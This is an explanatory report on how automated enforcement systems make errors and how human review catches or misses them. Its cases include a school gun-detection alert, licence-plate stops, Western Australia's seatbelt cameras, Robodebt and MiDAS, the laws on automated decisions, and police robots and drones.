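The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general established how the principal came to report a cancelled alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image of Allen's hand. The investigators noted that a person zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation text. The principal said they noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

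Four students sued in November 2026, and their complaint is more critical of the principal. It alleges that she took a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent it to the school's officer, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says that she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on these claims. Whether she ignored the cancellation or missed it matters for her liability, but either way, someone whose job was not to review alerts could still set off an armed response.

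The complaint says police made all four teenagers kneel at gunpoint, then handcuffed and searched them, IBTimes UK reports. It also says the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If so, they missed a third chance to catch the error.

The school officials took about two minutes to do what a reviewer should do, but their decision didn't reliably reach everyone who could act on the alert. Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", and its software could do more to ensure this. The link in the original message could open on a screen with the word "cancelled" across the image, so that anyone enlarging the hand would see it. The system could also send alerts to principals only after a reviewer has validated them. If the gun were real, that would delay the alert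 by a minute or two, which is serious in a school shooting. The district would have to weigh that delay against the risk of sending armed police in response to a crisp packet.

Recipients would also judge alerts better if they knew how rarely the alerts are right. According to the complaint, this one carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. Someone who sees the 90 per cent rating without knowing the second figure will probably take the alert far too seriously.

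The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with the Omnilert app so that everyone sees the same thing. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

### Licence-plate stops

A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and compares it with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, often called a hot list. When the reader reports a match, an officer can check it by reading the plate and comparing the vehicle with the one on the list.

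One night in 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus, producing a number that belonged to a grey GMC truck. The officers in the police car couldn't make out the plate in the blurry photograph and radioed other units. The sergeant who stopped Green assumed they had verified the match and did not read the whole plate himself. Officers held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful, because an unconfirmed match does not automatically justify a stop.

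In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, officers held Brittney Gilliam and four children at gunpoint. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) lists this as a misread plate. Aurora police said at the time that the number matched but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with a Montana plate. Gilliam's car had Colorado plates. If the police account is right, checking the vehicle type and the plate's state would have caught the error.

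The Institute for Justice is a law firm that represents residents suing over plate readers in San Jose and Norfolk, so it has a stake in the subject. It analysed 27 wrongful stops since 2018, and its list has grown to 37. Officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of the 27. The firm collected the cases from media reports and court records, which are unlikely to include a driver whom officers politely released after two minutes, so this is not the rate for wrongful stops in general.

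It attributes about a third of the cases to machine errors and the rest to people, who, for example, entered a wrong number or left a recovered car on the hot list. Checking the plate by eye catches a digit the machine misread, but not an outdated hot list entry, because the plate really is on the list. To catch an outdated entry, an officer has to ask whoever made it whether the car is still missing.

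The firm also calculates that Flock Safety, the largest supplier, must produce more than a billion inaccurate readings a month, because Flock claims 93 per cent accuracy on 20 billion. Most of these can't lead to a stop, since a misread number causes an alert only if it matches one on a hot list. Figures from Roseville, California, are a better indication. According to the firm, misread plates caused 71 per cent of the 1,427 alerts there over two years, or about 1,000 false alerts. The list of wrongful stops includes none from Roseville, so officers there presumably caught most of the errors.

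### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make one doubt it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

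Many of the students followed the machine even though the experiment gave them reliable independent information. They were not professionals, and using a flight simulator differs from reviewing a queue of photographs. Still, the result implies that New York's reviewers would need a correct kerb map but that the map alone would not be enough.

Two follow-up studies tested ways to reduce these errors. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by the same researchers and Bonnie Rosenblatt, found that pairs made them as often as people working alone. After training about automation bias, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but did not miss fewer events. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to answer for their accuracy. Occasionally auditing a reviewer may therefore prevent more errors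 than adding a second one.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. The prediction conflicted with other evidence the participants were given. The results suggest that algorithms have no special authority over officials, but they don't show that officials catch an algorithm's mistakes, because officials could be deferring to both sources equally.

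Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Unlike a parking reviewer who has only a video, they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

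### When review works

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and cited evidence that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that rules relying on this judgment therefore give false reassurance and let agencies adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the employee who approved the decision. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show by testing that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public approval.

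New York fits the argument because the city could say that a person reviewed every ticket, but it declined to say how many people reviewed them or why they had missed hundreds of errors.

Reviewers do reject large numbers of false flags, as they did in Victoria, Queensland and the Greek pilot. This doesn't refute Green, who was largely concerned with algorithms that predict or recommend. An official can often see from a photograph whether a driver was wrongly flagged, but can't see whether a prediction that someone will commit a crime is correct. This makes review of camera images one of the more favourable cases for human oversight.

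Even a very good reviewer can't fully compensate for poor software. In the invented example of 1,000,000 drivers, the low threshold produced 4,750 correct flags and 49,750 false ones. Suppose reviewers reject 98 per cent of the false flags and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. They would approve 995 fines for innocent drivers and about 4,510 for offenders, so 18 per cent of the fines would be wrong. With the high threshold and the same reviewers, about 20 fines would go to innocent drivers, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

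However, reviewers might miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for particular objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who approves 99 flags in a row may likewise overlook an error in the hundredth. Victoria's reviewers, by contrast, reject nearly everything and are more likely to throw out a real offence.

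New York's speed cameras show that reviewers can make that second mistake too. Verra Mobility, which also supplied HADECS3X, reviews the pictures first, and city technicians review the ones it accepts. The contractor rejected 36.6 per cent of events in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* (2024). The largest category was missing or temporary plates, so many of these events were rejected because the city had nobody to bill, not because the camera was wrong about the speed.

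The auditors checked a random sample of 195 rejections and found that 12 were mistaken and that Verra couldn't substantiate another 11. Four of ten pictures that Verra had rejected as having no vehicle in them did have one. One camera in Queens recorded 702 speeding events in a month, and only 13 led to notices. City staff hadn't caught these problems because they never saw rejected events, and Verra deleted the records after 45 days. But the auditors concluded that the city issued its notices accurately, which is some evidence that two-stage review protects drivers when the question is as simple as which car was speeding.

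An agency can test its reviewers by mixing flags it knows are wrong into their normal work. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see. If reviewers approved 10 of 200 planted errors, the agency would know that about 5 per cent of errors like these get through. The planted errors should include flags for cars in legal parking zones and for offences during warning periods, as well as blurry images of phones. These tests would supply the kind of evidence Green asks for and give reviewers a reason to expect the machine to be wrong sometimes.

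### Can a camera fine go out without review?

Press accounts conflict on where human review is required. BGR's *AI Traffic Cameras Are Watching Your Every Move* claims that cameras in Australia and the United Kingdom "may not require a human to review the footage", but that all citations in the United States must go through human review. The article cites no law or agency for this. It also wrongly says that most of New York's 3,800 mistaken tickets went to legally parked vehicles, when fewer than one in four did.

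More direct accounts describe a check in each of these places:

| Place | Who checks before a fine | Basis for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | The vendor's staff, then two people at the revenue office | Procedure described by state auditors |
| Victoria | The contractor's staff, then Victoria Police | Procedure described by state auditors |
| England, motorway speed cameras | Police, using data from National Highways | Police decide whether to prosecute |
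| New York City | City technicians | State law treats a technician's sworn certificate, based on the images, as evidence |
| California, bus cameras | Law enforcement or transport staff | The state's Vehicle Code requires a qualified person to review the images |
| Netherlands, parking cars | Enforcement officers | Reported practice |
| Greece | Traffic police | Reported practice, with some doubt about whether it covers every notice |
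| China | The agency that imposes the penalty | The Administrative Penalty Law |

BGR's claim is therefore wrong about these Australian and English programmes. Its claim about the United States fits the examples here, including Los Angeles, where the city's transport department says its staff review every potential violation from its new bus cameras (Mass Transit, *LADOT, city of Chicago advance automated bus lane enforcement*). But American states write their own camera laws, so examples from a few cities can't show that the claim holds nationwide.

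If only an agency's own practice requires a human check, the agency may also be able to shorten or drop it without asking the legislature. Queensland could use one reviewer instead of two, or let a program approve the flags with the highest confidence scores and leave the doubtful ones to people. European data-protection regulators have already considered enforcement with no human check, and their guidance, revised in 2018, gives speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making.

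## Penalties issued before a person has judged the case

A driver who is fined for speeding on camera evidence alone has to review the case themselves. To contest a mistaken fine, they have to notice the letter, recognise the mistake, find evidence and object before a deadline. Someone who has moved house may never see the letter, and someone who can't remember an ordinary drive three weeks ago may not know that the fine is wrong.

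In a milder version of this, staff check the photograph but know nothing about the driver's circumstances, so nobody has judged the rest of the case.

### What it costs to contest a fine

An innocent driver who contests a fine spends time on it and may still lose:

expected cost of contesting = value of the time spent + chance of losing × (fine + any court costs)

In this invented example, the driver values an hour at 30 dollars. Asking the agency for a review takes three hours and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Going to court takes ten hours and succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but losing adds 200 dollars in costs.

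| Fine | Cost of paying at once | Expected cost of a review | Expected cost of going to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $110 | $123 | $347 |
| $550 | $550 | $255 | $413 |

An innocent driver with a good chance of winning still saves 13 dollars by paying the smaller fine. With these figures, a review is worth requesting only for fines above about 129 dollars. Discounts for prompt payment raise that threshold. English councils halve parking penalties that drivers pay within 14 days. With a similar discount here, paying would cost 55 dollars, compared with 123 for a review. Penalty points lower the threshold, because a driver close to losing a licence has a reason to fight even a small fine.

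The agency could make the same check much more cheaply. A reviewer who earns 30 dollars an hour and spends 30 seconds on an image costs 25 cents per flag, while the driver's three hours cost 90 dollars at the same rate. Skipping the review saves the agency money because it would have to pay to check every flag, including the correct ones, while drivers bear the cost of the errors. But if reviewers caught the errors and each innocent driver would otherwise spend three hours on an objection, reviewing every flag would be cheaper overall once more than one in 360 was wrong.

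A low number of objections is weak evidence that the fines were correct, because paying can be cheaper than objecting. In Adelaide, drivers asked for a review of only 7 per cent of the 31,373 parking fines from the city's camera car in 2024–25. The council withdrew about a quarter of the fines it reviewed, according to techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026). It withdrew some for humanitarian reasons or because the offence was trifling, so not every withdrawn fine was a mistake.

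### Losing a licence over a passenger's seatbelt

Western Australia's phone and seatbelt cameras have led to fines since 8 October 2025. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, at least two people look at each flagged image before the state issues a fine. But reviewers who see a belt under a passenger's arm can't tell from the photograph whether the driver had buckled the passenger in correctly, or could have noticed at 100 km/h that the belt had moved.

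The driver is legally responsible either way. A seatbelt fine starts at 550 Australian dollars and four demerit points. Budget Direct's *Double Demerits WA* explains that a driver with a full licence reaches the limit at 12 points within three years, and a first-year provisional driver reaches it at four. One fine is therefore enough for a new driver to reach the limit. Points double on holiday weekends, when any driver would reach it with two fines.

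Western Australia issued 10,285 seatbelt fines in the first month, and "a high number" went to drivers because of a passenger's belt, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras catch WA's dangerous drivers*. Kirk, in *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers, children committing*, describes a mother called Janine whose daughter wore her belt under her arm on two consecutive days. Janine, the only earner in her family, went from no points to 16 and received more than 1,000 dollars in fines.

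Steven Shaw of Perth received four fines over two months, totalling more than 2,000 dollars and 20 points, because of how his passenger wore her seatbelt. He spent four months contesting them, and for two or three weeks he didn't know whether he still had a licence, according to Net FM's *Millions of dollars in AI camera fines wiped*. Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker, received four fines over a client with a neurological disorder. The authorities cancelled three, but she waited more than two months for an answer instead of the promised six weeks (Lam Giang, *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan*, 2026).

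Some drivers committed enough offences to lose their licence before the first notice reached them. Janine's two offences were a day apart, so a letter about the first could hardly have warned her before the second. A government spokesman told Kirk that later fines "can be waived" if the cameras record several offences before the first notice arrives, and that this was already happening. Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, also said the state had waived fines for people who received several in quick succession and "simply weren't aware", as Smy reported in *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*. Shaw's case is less clear, because some of his offences may have come after the first letter.

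The reports describe individual drivers and don't include the total number who lost their licences. "Losing a licence" can also mean different things, because a driver who reaches the points limit may choose a 12-month good-behaviour period, which Janine was considering, instead of disqualification. Drivers who choose this keep driving, but getting more than one further point in that year can double the original disqualification.

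Faster notice would have been the quickest remedy. Western Australia promises only to make "every effort" to send notices promptly, while police in England generally have to send the first notice of a speeding prosecution to the registered keeper within 14 days. Even that would have been too slow for Janine. A text message on the day of the offence, sent to drivers who had registered a phone number, might have prevented her second fine and would have made the roads safer sooner than a letter.

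### What Western Australia changed

The government kept the rule that drivers are responsible for their passengers, but it waived some repeat fines. For six months after new cameras began operating on the Mitchell Freeway in June 2026, it issued cautions instead of fines for the phone and seatbelt offences those cameras recorded.

It also began a review of penalties. Adrian Warner, the Road Safety Commissioner, stressed that this was not a review of the cameras, according to Page in *WA AI cameras*. "Nobody's changed any laws," he said, but the state was now "enforcing at scale". His review would consider probation for a first offence instead of a fine or points. He expected simple changes towards the end of 2026 and most others, including changes to the passenger rule, in 2027 or later.

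Warner's remark helps explain the anger. A police officer who stopped Janine would have told her about the belt, and could have heard her explanation and let her off with a warning. The law was just as strict before the cameras, but officers enforced it less often and could use discretion.

Contesting a fine remains slow. 4X4 Australia reports that the authorities told drivers to expect a response within 20 business days, and Figomnari waited much longer. According to Go To Court's *Seatbelt fine appeal*, police have 90 days to answer a request for review, but the driver must choose a court hearing within 28 days of the original notice. If that is right, a driver may have to decide about court before knowing the result of the review. Go To Court sells representation in these cases, so it has a reason to make the process sound daunting.

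People who paid their fines promptly may fare worse than those who contested them. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), a statement attacking the state government, says that people who paid are watching others have "identical fines withdrawn". An agency that finds the same fault in multiple fines can avoid this unfairness by reopening all the affected cases, including those of people who never objected.

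A related problem is who should pay the fine. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports that cameras in New South Wales detected 126,728 seatbelt offences in 2024–25, and that 88 per cent of the fines were for belts worn incorrectly. The motoring organisation NRMA wants drivers there to be able to nominate an adult passenger to receive the fine. That would have helped Shaw if his passenger was an adult, but it would not help the parent of a child who wriggles out of a belt.

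In 6PR's *'Robodebt on wheels'* (2026), Ross Taylor, coordinator of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, called the cameras "robo-debt on wheels". He objected that they had produced about 85,000 fines although 98 per cent of people in the state comply. Both figures can be true, because if 2 per cent of front-seat occupants break the rule, the cameras need to photograph only 4.25 million of them to find 85,000 breaches. His comparison with Robodebt fits the burden on the people fined better than the accuracy of the accusations, since most of the photographs presumably do show a badly worn belt.

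### When the notice comes too late to collect evidence

A driver who finds a ticket on the windscreen can photograph the signs and the car's position before leaving. If the penalty comes by post instead, the car has moved by the time the letter arrives, and the council may have repainted the kerb.

New South Wales stopped requiring immediate notice of parking fines in 2020. Drivers sometimes learned of a fine only weeks later, which made it harder to gather evidence, as the NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government parking reforms deliver big shift away from ticketless fines* acknowledges. Some reported getting several fines for the same offence before they knew of the first, according to the NRMA's *Ticketless parking fines abolished in NSW*. Drivers in Western Australia later had the same problem with seatbelt fines.

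The state reversed the policy in July 2025. Councils must now usually leave a notice on the car. When they don't, they have to issue the fine within seven days (Western Weekender's *Ticketless parking fines officially out from today*). They also have to photograph the vehicle and the relevant signs, and the driver can request the pictures. This returns some of the work of collecting evidence to the agency.

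South Australia proposed similar rules in November 2026. Adelaide's camera car records possible offences, an officer reviews the photographs at the office, and the letter can take up to two weeks. One driver received a $342 fine for stopping in a bicycle lane. The council cancelled it after his dashcam showed he was waiting for traffic to pass before reversing into a parking space. techAU points out that a physical notice doesn't correct a wrong judgment. But it would help drivers who have no dashcam.

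### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, put the burden of proof on people who received welfare payments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income over a longer period, often a whole year. Software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't explain the difference, the software treated it as a debt.

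Anna, a hypothetical worker, earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and had no job for the other half. Her benefit was $600 a fortnight, and the rules would have reduced it by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above $100. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits.

| For each of Anna's 13 fortnights on benefits | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
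| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The 13 fortnights add up to a debt of 5,850 dollars, although Anna owes nothing. The software had assigned half of her wages to months when she wasn't working.

Averaging also fails for someone who is on benefits all year but works irregularly. Someone who earns 2,000 dollars one fortnight and nothing the next should receive 600 dollars in benefits over the two fortnights, because a benefit can't fall below zero. Averaging gives 150 dollars for each fortnight, or 300 in total, which creates a false debt of 300 dollars. The method works for people with steady wages, which many people who move in and out of benefits don't have.

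Before the scheme, officials who found a mismatch generally looked for better evidence, for example by asking an employer. The automated scheme left that work to the recipient, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. This let the government pursue far more people and removed the step at which an official could notice that Anna had been unemployed.

Some recipients won appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, repeatedly ruled that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to everyone else, so the software went on making the same mistake. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

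In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. The commission recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

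The scheme had claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people. In 2020 the government began refunding what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay 112 million dollars in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million, subject to the court's approval.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud accusations with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in October 2013. The system looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it also spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same error Robodebt made with earnings from a longer period.

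When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had found work. If a claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case, even if the claimant had never seen the questionnaire.

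The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and charged 12 per cent interest. A disputed 2,000 dollars could become a bill for 10,000 before interest. It collected by taking money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its own findings. It first examined 22,427 automated findings and reversed 93 per cent. Its final review in 2017 covered more cases and separated them by how the agency had reached the decision:

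| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Some of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid through an honest mistake. Penalizing them was still wrong, because the penalty required a finding of fraud, and fraud requires intent.

The lower reversal rate suggests that staff caught some errors, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases. A reversal rate of 44 per cent is still appalling for accusations of fraud, so brief human involvement did not make these decisions safe.

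In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants sue officials over a lack of proper notice and opportunity to respond. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's highest court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of the state constitution. The state then agreed to settle for $20 million.

Neither system needed sophisticated AI. Robodebt's central error was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and laws that apply only to AI may not cover software of this kind.

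### European and British law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A government that wants fully automated fines would use the last exception.

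In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

By the same reasoning, a court might treat a camera's flag as the real decision if officials approved nearly every flag without checking it. This would be much harder to argue in Victoria, where reviewers reject about 95 per cent of flags.

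When the police or another competent authority processes data to prosecute offences, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. SCHUFA interpreted the GDPR, so it is persuasive here but not decisive. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that harm or significantly affect a person unless EU or national law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The intervention can come after the decision, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every fine in advance.

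The EU AI Act requires more, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Agencies that use them must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out. The high-risk list includes AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and some law-enforcement tools, such as AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence. It doesn't expressly mention seatbelt cameras. The act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

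These duties were set to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Britain has moved from generally prohibiting significant automated decisions towards permitting them with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and its main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make such decisions more freely, except where they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should prevent an agency from avoiding the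 rules by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. The act also changed the parallel rules for the police.

| Law | Position on fully automated decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibits significant ones, with exceptions | In force |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Prohibits harmful ones unless a law authorises them and gives a right to human intervention | In force through national laws |
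| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Permits most, with safeguards | In force |

The British rules and the directive both allow human review to come only after the penalty. They protect drivers who know about their right to this review and have time to use it, so the burden of contesting a penalty matters as much under these laws as it does in Perth.

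### A camera fine under American due process

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property or liberty without due process, and courts decide how much process a situation requires. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could stop Eldridge's disability benefits before an oral hearing, because he could respond in writing first and have a full hearing later. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

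For a 100-dollar camera fine, the private interest is small, and the city can refund the money. This favours letting the hearing come later.

The second factor depends on how often the machine makes mistakes. Checking each case adds little for a speed camera that is rarely wrong. But if software flags ten innocent drivers for every guilty one, a quick look at the image prevents many wrong fines. A full hearing before every fine would add much less, because drivers who object get one anyway.

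The two safeguards also affect the government's interest differently. New York can't hold 40,000 hearings a day before sending its camera notices, but it can have staff look at 40,000 images. A fine with a human check, clear notice and a later hearing would probably pass the test. Fines issued by imprecise software without a human check would be vulnerable to challenge, because the check could have been added at little cost. American courts have generally been fairly tolerant of camera fines. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), a federal appeals court let the city fine a car's owner for a red-light offence even if someone else had been driving.

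Losing a licence is more serious, since people may need it to work. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed Illinois to take a driver's licence for repeated convictions without first holding a new hearing, partly because the driver had already had the chance to contest each conviction. An American state with cameras like Western Australia's could rely on that reasoning only if it waited until drivers had received every notice and had time to contest it, rather than suspending licences as soon as the cameras had recorded enough offences.

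### A human decision or a well-tested one

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearings designed for human officials work badly when a program makes the decision. Officials can't explain the program's reasoning, and they tend to trust its decisions. Programmers may also change the law by accident, as in Colorado, where they put hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

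She proposed that systems record the rules and facts behind each decision, that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer, and that agencies avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. She thought courts applying *Mathews* should recognise that a thorough examination of a program is worth more than one in a single dispute, because finding one fault in the program can correct thousands of cases.

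Aziz Huq, also a law professor, rejects a general right to have a person decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds none sufficient. Human officials also make mistakes and discriminate, and their reasons can be just as hard to inspect. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system whose errors and treatment of different groups meet suitable standards.

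Citron and Huq both want agencies to test their software, but they differ most over what a person adds in the individual case. Robodebt strongly supports Huq on this point. An official who had to apply the averaging rule to Anna would have calculated the same false debt, while a test on a few hundred people with known payslips would have exposed the method's errors before it harmed anyone. Testing also protects people who never appeal. But accuracy tests would not have settled whether the debts were lawful, and the government did not face that question until individual legal challenges forced it to.

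The Western Australian seatbelt cases fit Citron's argument better. The software could classify every belt correctly and still lead to a fine for a parent who had buckled a child in correctly before setting off. Parliament could excuse all such parents, not just those who object. But the camera images would not show which parents had checked the belt at the start of the journey, so somebody would still have to hear their accounts.

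## Force used by drones and robots

An appeal cannot undo an injury caused by a police robot, so any check on a decision to use force has to happen before the robot uses its weapon.

### From a threat to a use of force

An officer facing a possible threat normally works through six steps: identify the person, judge the danger, warn, allow time to comply, choose the means, and stop once the danger has passed. The steps overlap, and an officer may skip the warning if giving it would lead to someone's death. Machines already do parts of this work.

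| Step | What existing machines do | What the remote operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Supply video; some software follows a person whom an operator has selected | Decides who the target is |
| Judge the danger | Some software flags objects that look like guns | Decides whether the person threatens anyone |
| Warn | Carry the operator's voice or a recording | Decides whether and when to warn |
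| Allow time to comply | Hold position without risk to an officer | Decides how long to wait |
| Choose the means | Carry whatever the agency loaded | Decides whether to use it |
| Stop | End an electric shock after a preset time | Watches for surrender and decides whether to continue |

Agencies largely decide what kind of force a drone or robot can use before they deploy it. If a drone carries only tear gas, its operator can only choose whether to use it. The weapon also affects whether the operator can stop the force once it has begun. An operator can cut short some electric shocks but can't call back a canister that is already falling.

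No report shows any of the police machines described here using autonomous force, although a turret in Hebron automates some of the aiming.

### Dallas and the American rules

In the Dallas robot bombing of 2016, police officers made all of these decisions themselves. Micah Johnson had killed five officers and wounded eleven other people, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. After negotiations broke down, the officers sent in a robot carrying a bomb. They could not use the bomb to apply a little force first and see whether he gave up.

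Several commentators thought the robot made little legal difference. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, wrote that the choice of weapon doesn't necessarily change the constitutional test for lethal force. A commentary from the Future of Life Institute compared the command that detonated the bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger. Cato suggested that policymakers try to make encounters between police and citizens safer and less frequent instead of writing special rules for new tools.

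Using a bomb is harder to defend. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, pointed out that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade too. Johnson had a rifle and claimed to have planted bombs, so waiting also carried a risk. But once the officers were behind cover, the case for killing him depended on whom he could still harm, and the robot didn't need protecting. Isaacs and colleagues report that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker that same year.

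In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases. The department's robots had no guns, and it planned to attach explosives to remote-controlled machines, as in Dallas, with a senior officer's approval. The board reversed the decision a week later after a public backlash. Oakland's police had considered a similar policy that autumn and dropped it. Both proposals became public largely because a California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for military-style equipment, including robots.

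In 2015, North Dakota's legislators considered a bill that would have banned all weapons on police drones. They amended it to ban only lethal ones, which left room for Tasers and tear gas. The law restricts weapons by how they are classified and doesn't specify whether a person must fire them or a program may, although police drones of that period had human pilots.

In New Orleans, a possible change of policy came to light because activists read a manual on a police website. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* gives the sequence:

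| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | The police publish a drone manual that bans weapons of any kind |
| 16 April 2026 | A police captain tells the city council that no drones in the French Quarter are armed |
| 21 June 2026 | Date on a revised manual that allows weapons with the police superintendent's written approval |
| 24 June 2026 | The council votes 4 to 3 to fund more drones, after the police say they will not be armed |
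| 30 June 2026 | The revised manual disappears from the website |
| 1 July 2026 | Date on a new manual that bans weapons and hazardous materials |

The police called the June text an early draft and said they would not arm drones. They did not explain how a draft got onto the public website, or who had added a permission missing from the 2024 manual. The text might have been copied from another agency's manual, or somebody in the department may have wanted the option. Nothing reported about the manual suggests that software could fire a weapon, so a police pilot would have operated the drone.

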